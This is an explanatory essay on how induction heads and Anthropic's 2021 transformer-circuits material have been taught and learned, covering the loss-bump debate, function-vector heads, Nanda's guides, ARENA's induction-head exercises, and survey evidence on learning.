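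A viewer who posts as jimrandomh questioned the explanation itself. At about 19 minutes into Olsson's video, the predictions that improve across the bump looked to jimrandomh like ordinary bigrams, which a one-layer model could start learning at once, so it was unclear what would delay them. jimrandomh suggested that several units in the first layer race to learn the same thing, until the second layer settles on some and disconnects the rest. The disconnected units would then be free to learn something else, and the loss would fall quickly again. A graph later in the video seemed to fit this suggestion, because it showed some heads starting to become induction heads and then turning back.

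Olah described the same behaviour in the Stanford lecture, where many heads "rush to be induction heads" and only a few remain. The race may therefore be real, but it explains the bump poorly. A fixed bigram would help as much the first time a phrase appears as the second, whereas the model improves mainly on repeats. The one-layer models with mixed keys also acquire in-context learning, although they have no second layer to select among competing heads. Other researchers have since found that the bump has two stages. Previous-token heads start to form in the first, while the loss hardly changes, and the rest of the induction circuit forms in the second.

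### How far induction heads explain in-context learning

In the lecture, Olah's "present theory" was that two algorithms drive in-context learning: the crude copying of one-layer models and the induction heads of deeper ones. As an example, he made up a task in which each line pairs a colour or a month with an animal or a fruit, and the combination determines whether the line is labelled true or false. An induction head in a large model attended to earlier lines of the same type, such as another month followed by an animal, which helped the model predict the label. Olah thought this made the theory far more plausible but said that other mechanisms could well be involved.

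*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using prompts with a few worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The attention heads with the largest effect on the answer attended mainly to the answers in the earlier examples, as induction heads would. But several of them didn't behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. Researchers use the term "function-vector heads" for heads that carry a representation of the task.

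Yin and Steinhardt compare induction heads and function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using models of 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They find that the two mechanisms are distinct, though correlated. When they removed heads of each kind, performance on tasks with a few examples depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

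This doesn't refute the bump paper, which measured the fall in loss over long texts, not success at particular tasks. Its evidence on small models stands. But Olsson and colleagues also hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. That now looks wrong for learning a task from examples, where induction heads may matter mainly as a step towards something else.

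### What unfinished work offers a learner

The videos let the two viewers question the evidence about three months before the finished account appeared. Olsson replied under Hubinger's post that the first paper covered roughly the first half of the playlist and that a second, on the bump, was under way. The second paper thanks Hubinger, among others, for correspondence. The videos also show how the researchers got from a bump in a curve to particular heads, which a finished paper tends to leave out. Anthropic's team still publishes some preliminary work. *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary experiments, described for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

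But Hubinger and jimrandomh could already judge a loss curve for themselves. A beginner is told that errors are likely but has no way to find them. The playlist's page says the first couple of videos are out of date, but it doesn't say what has changed or list any corrections.

The Stanford lecture is easier to follow, mainly because of its order. Olah first explains why anyone would want to reverse engineer a neural network, then presents the sudden jump in in-context learning as a mystery, before showing any equations. The jump appears in two-layer models but not in one-layer models, so the audience knows why it is about to study both. Olah then proposes induction heads as a possible explanation and tests it. Students could also interrupt. One objected that a model given a few sums hasn't learned arithmetic, only recognized what to do. Olah partly agreed, but pointed out that models can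 also pick up made-up functions from a prompt.

In the lecture, which covered unpublished work, Olah warned that some of the ideas were "still a little bit confused", went through the algebra quickly and skipped the method for measuring virtual heads to save time. The lecture is probably the better starting point for a newcomer, followed by the paper for details and then the playlist. Nanda later recorded a slower alternative, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which he reads through the paper for three hours and comments on which parts are still valid.

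## How newcomers and later tutorials used the material

People who taught or learned this subject after 2021 seem to have used the paper much more than the exercises. Several tutorials credit the paper. Others overlap with it only on induction heads, its best-known topic, which isn't enough to show that they drew on the exercises.

### Nanda's guides to the paper

By early 2023 Nanda had left Anthropic and was doing independent research. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) said he was also "producing resources to help build the field". The three-hour walkthrough was one of these resources. Nanda considered the paper the coolest he had worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". In the video he tries to explain the confusing parts, and points out which other parts he thinks readers undervalue and which he thinks are a waste of time. He called the format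 an experiment and warned that his former co-authors might not agree with him.

One viewer thought the video was fantastic but hadn't quite figured the material out and planned to watch it again. The viewer had the most trouble with induction heads and asked for more examples. Nanda replied with a link to a tutorial on the topic and said he had since bought a graphics tablet for the mathematics. This is only one comment, but Exercises 2 and 3 of the problem set break induction heads into small steps, so they might have helped.

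Nanda also wrote guides for people who weren't ready for the paper. In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith recommend building GPT-2 by filling in a template notebook without copying and pasting. The notebook includes tests, so learners find out at once whether their code works. Nanda and Smith write that anyone who can do this basically understands the full transformer architecture.

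That may be true of the architecture, but the 2021 exercises teach a different skill, which is choosing the numbers in $W_Q$ yourself. Someone who builds GPT-2 writes the code that multiplies a vector by $W_Q$, and training supplies the numbers. They could finish the notebook with no idea which numbers would make a head find an earlier copy of a word.

Nanda and Smith now recommend a later guide, *Concrete Steps for Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a better starting point. In it, Nanda asks learners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, because a simple experiment on a small model takes only minutes. The guide still relies on the paper's results, and advises anyone investigating a new behaviour to first check whether bigrams, skip-trigrams, copying or induction could explain it. For practice, Nanda recommends Callum McDougall's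 tutorials on induction heads and TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and changing a language model's internal activations, with the goal of understanding about 80% of the solutions.

### Finding an induction head in a trained model

McDougall founded ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering that runs in London and publishes its coding exercises for free. Its chapter 1.2 introduces interpretability through TransformerLens and induction heads. A typical task is to find the induction heads in a model that someone else has trained:

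1. Draw $n$ random tokens and write the sequence out twice, after a start token.
2. Run the model on the result, and have TransformerLens save every head's attention pattern.
3. Compare the model's predictions on the two halves. The first half is unpredictable, while the second is easy for a model that can look back and copy.
4. For each head, average the attention that each token in the second half pays to the token after its first copy.

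With the start token at position 0, the first copy of token $i$ is at $i-n$ and the token after it at $i-n+1$. The score for a head is therefore

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}.$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. With $n = 50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over every position available to it scores about 0.014.

*Exercise Class 5*, from a University of Copenhagen course that credits ARENA as its inspiration, gives figures for the third step. The average log probability of the correct token is −6.289 on the first half and −0.843 on the second, so the typical probability rises from about 0.2% to 43%. *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines*, a coding tutorial, uses an easier version of the test with an invented name. After "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", the model should predict "Hart".

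The score has no natural cut-off. In *Observing and Validating Induction heads in SOLU-8l-old*, poppingtonic applied the same test to a less familiar model, compared the scores with those of GPT-2 small, and left open whether the method itself is reproducible.

A high score also doesn't show how the head works. Both algorithms in the problem set end with a head that attends to the token after the earlier copy, so both would score well. To tell them apart, a learner has to find out whether the earlier head passes on a position or the content of a token. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial guide to the chapter, treats attention patterns as clues and looks for the mechanism in the weights. A learner can also investigate with a hook, which arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability* defines as a function called at a named activation while the model runs.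 The learner can use the hook to set a suspected previous-token head's output to zero and see whether the later head's score falls.

Finding a circuit and writing one by hand teach different things. A learner can calculate a head's induction score correctly without knowing why induction takes two layers, while writing the weights usually makes the reason clear. But writing weights doesn't give learners practice in deciding whether a head that puts 60% of its attention in the right place counts as an induction head. It is probably better to write a circuit first, because that makes the formula for the score obvious.

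The overlap with Exercises 2 and 3 doesn't show that McDougall drew on them. The random-token test appears in the 2021 paper but not in the problem set. According to *ARENA*, a set of notes by a member of a study group, the programme is based on MLAB, a bootcamp run by Redwood Research.

### Worked examples and puzzles by other learners

Some learners made their own examples. One had followed the algebra of the QK and OV matrices in the paper but lacked an intuition for what they did in practice. This learner trained transformers with one layer and one head to output the largest of two to six numbers, each between 0 and 63. A plot of the QK matrix for every pair of numbers was unreadable at first, because it left out position. Adding the position vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$ fixed this:

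$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_E t_i + p_i)^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, (W_E t_j + p_j)$$

The attention score now rose with the size of the number at position $j$. In the output table, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, each number raised its own output score more than any other number's. The head therefore attended to the largest number and copied it. Writing such a head by hand would require only a query that is the same for every token and a key that grows with the number.

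Before giving the answer, the learner asks readers to work out how a transformer could do the task. This is similar in approach to the 2021 problems, although the learner presents the post as an explanation of the paper.

McDougall also set monthly puzzles, in which participants had to work out the algorithm of a small trained model. In one, the model was given a string of letters from a to j and had to output the first letter that had appeared only once so far. The published solution uses the paper's method of splitting a model into separate paths. Some paths lower the scores of repeated letters, and others raise the scores of letters likely to be unique.

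In the model's second layer, one head handled the letters a and c, another handled d, e, f and j, and the third handled b, g, h and i. Someone writing weights by hand would probably not choose this division. McDougall noted that the model could have implemented a better algorithm than the one it learned. A learner who has seen only hand-written heads may expect trained ones to be tidier than they are.

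The work closest to the problem set is the exercise on Fruit of Preterition. Its author wrote it after friends said they kept discovering that they didn't understand transformers as well as they had thought. The author links to the 2021 exercises and calls them "doubtless quite good", but had only glanced at them, so the exercise cites the problem set without adapting it. An illustration from ARENA's chapter 1.2 explains the final task.

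The reader tries each of six tasks without a positional encoding and then with one. The tasks include predicting B whenever the current token is A, predicting B when the *previous* token is A, and predicting B if A has appeared anywhere. The last of the six is a complete induction head. The first doesn't strictly need an attention head, since the embedding and unembedding can store bigrams by themselves. The second shows why position matters, because a single attention layer without positional information can't distinguish the previous token from earlier ones.

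Writing labels instead of numbers makes the exercise quicker than the 2021 one but hides some difficulties. In a task where A leads to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, the author tried for 20 minutes and couldn't remove some unwanted interference between the terms. GPT-5 wrote the only worked solution, which is for the first task, and the author corrected it.

### The advice in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Nanda updated his advice, telling newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then move on to research projects of one to five days and fill any gaps as they notice them. He still recommends the 2021 paper, but mainly for learners to give to a language model, which writes exercises to test their intuitions about transformers.

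In the section on the basics, Nanda doesn't list the 2021 problem set but does ask learners to understand singular value decomposition and the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices, which the set's opening questions apply to attention heads. The rest of the section is mostly about coding. Nanda advises learners to write a simple transformer from scratch and then prioritize the first three parts of ARENA's chapter 1.2, which cover tools, direct observation and patching (replacing activations in one run of a model with those from another).

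A language model can write exercises on whatever confuses a learner and mark the answers, but it may make mistakes a beginner won't notice. Nanda suggests comparing several models' answers, and presenting one's own work as someone else's to get honest criticism. Learners can check hand-written weights more reliably by multiplying the matrices in a few lines of code and seeing where the head attends, which also makes up for the missing solution to Exercise 3.

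Nanda tells learners to use language models as tutors when they work through ARENA, but not to paste in code. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* pairs each reading from the 2021 paper with an ARENA notebook on the same concepts, but its author plans to have tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the vast majority of the project's code. The author calls this an experiment in how much of the work one can delegate and still understand the result. Pencil-and-paper problems could be a useful test of that understanding if learners solve them without AI.

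Nanda also used to be excited about reverse engineering whole models, but he now thinks that goal is "basically doomed", because a model has a long tail of minor heuristics that nobody could fully describe. He prefers partial understanding that is useful in practice, and advises against new work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. This weakens one reason for doing the 2021 exercises, which was to work toward understanding transformers down to individual parameters. They still have a more modest use, because anyone who reads an attention pattern needs to know what information an attention head can and can't move.

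Interest in the paper itself has lasted. Poncini credited both the paper and McDougall's tutorial in a 2024 talk, *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*. In notes from April 2026, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a reader described the paper's framework as the foundation for everything that followed in the field.

Induction heads now share ARENA's course time with many newer topics. Staff greatly expanded the material after the January–February 2026 course. In the next course, in May and June, the single week on transformers and interpretability also covered linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output. This left little time for writing matrices by hand. ARENA reports that several participants found the pace too intense, and some said they got through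 only about half of the material. One asked whether the course should put less emphasis on interpretability because the industry's priorities had shifted.

### Evidence on learning

The most direct evidence that the exercises are useful is the statement on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they helped the people who wrote them. Those people were already experts and were inventing the framework as they went. The exercises may well have exposed gaps in their understanding, but those gaps would differ from a beginner's.

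Recommendations have similar limits. Hubinger, who praised the playlist, was an established researcher, not a newcomer. Nanda has taught many newcomers, so his opinion about what helps them carries more weight, but he acknowledges that many of the resources he recommends are his own. He is also assessing a whole programme of study, not the effect of any one exercise.

Learners' accounts show that people can use the later tutorials without a teacher. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes completing an exercise from Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum in about eight hours, with most of that time spent on ARENA's material, which also supplied helper functions. Such accounts give a realistic idea of the work involved, but they come from people who finished and chose to write about it, so they can't show how many gave up.

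The only figures come from ARENA, which asks participants to rate themselves out of 10 before and after the course. The table shows the average ratings from ARENA's reports on its two 2026 courses, along with participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the week's material alone.

| | January–February (29 people) | May–June (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
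| Identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn it alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

An earlier group, in 2025, went from 3.4 to 6.1 in interpretability, according to ARENA. Gains of around three points in each of these three groups are unlikely to be chance, and participants leave feeling more capable. The second group of 2026 gained less after the material was expanded, which might have made it too much for one week. But that group also had more academics and fewer software engineers, so the cause is unclear from these figures.

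Participants' ratings of their own ability are weak evidence of what they can do. ARENA had no comparison group, and it chose its participants partly for technical ability, so they might have learned a lot from any good course. When ARENA later asked the first group of 2026 how accurately they had rated themselves at the start, about as many thought their ratings had been too high as too low. This gives some support to the starting scores but none to the final ones, which are more likely to be inflated because participants gave them just after an enjoyable course. One participant in the second group thought the main benefit was structure and motivation, not faster learning.

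The ratings, even if accurate, are for a week of lectures, pair programming and help from teaching assistants, so they can't show how much the induction-head task contributed. They also provide no evidence about the 2021 problem set.

One could test that problem set by giving it to some learners while others spent the same number of hours on the paper or a coding tutorial. Both groups would then try to work out the algorithm of an unfamiliar small model. McDougall's monthly puzzles would suit this well because they have published solutions and a learner's confidence doesn't affect the mark.
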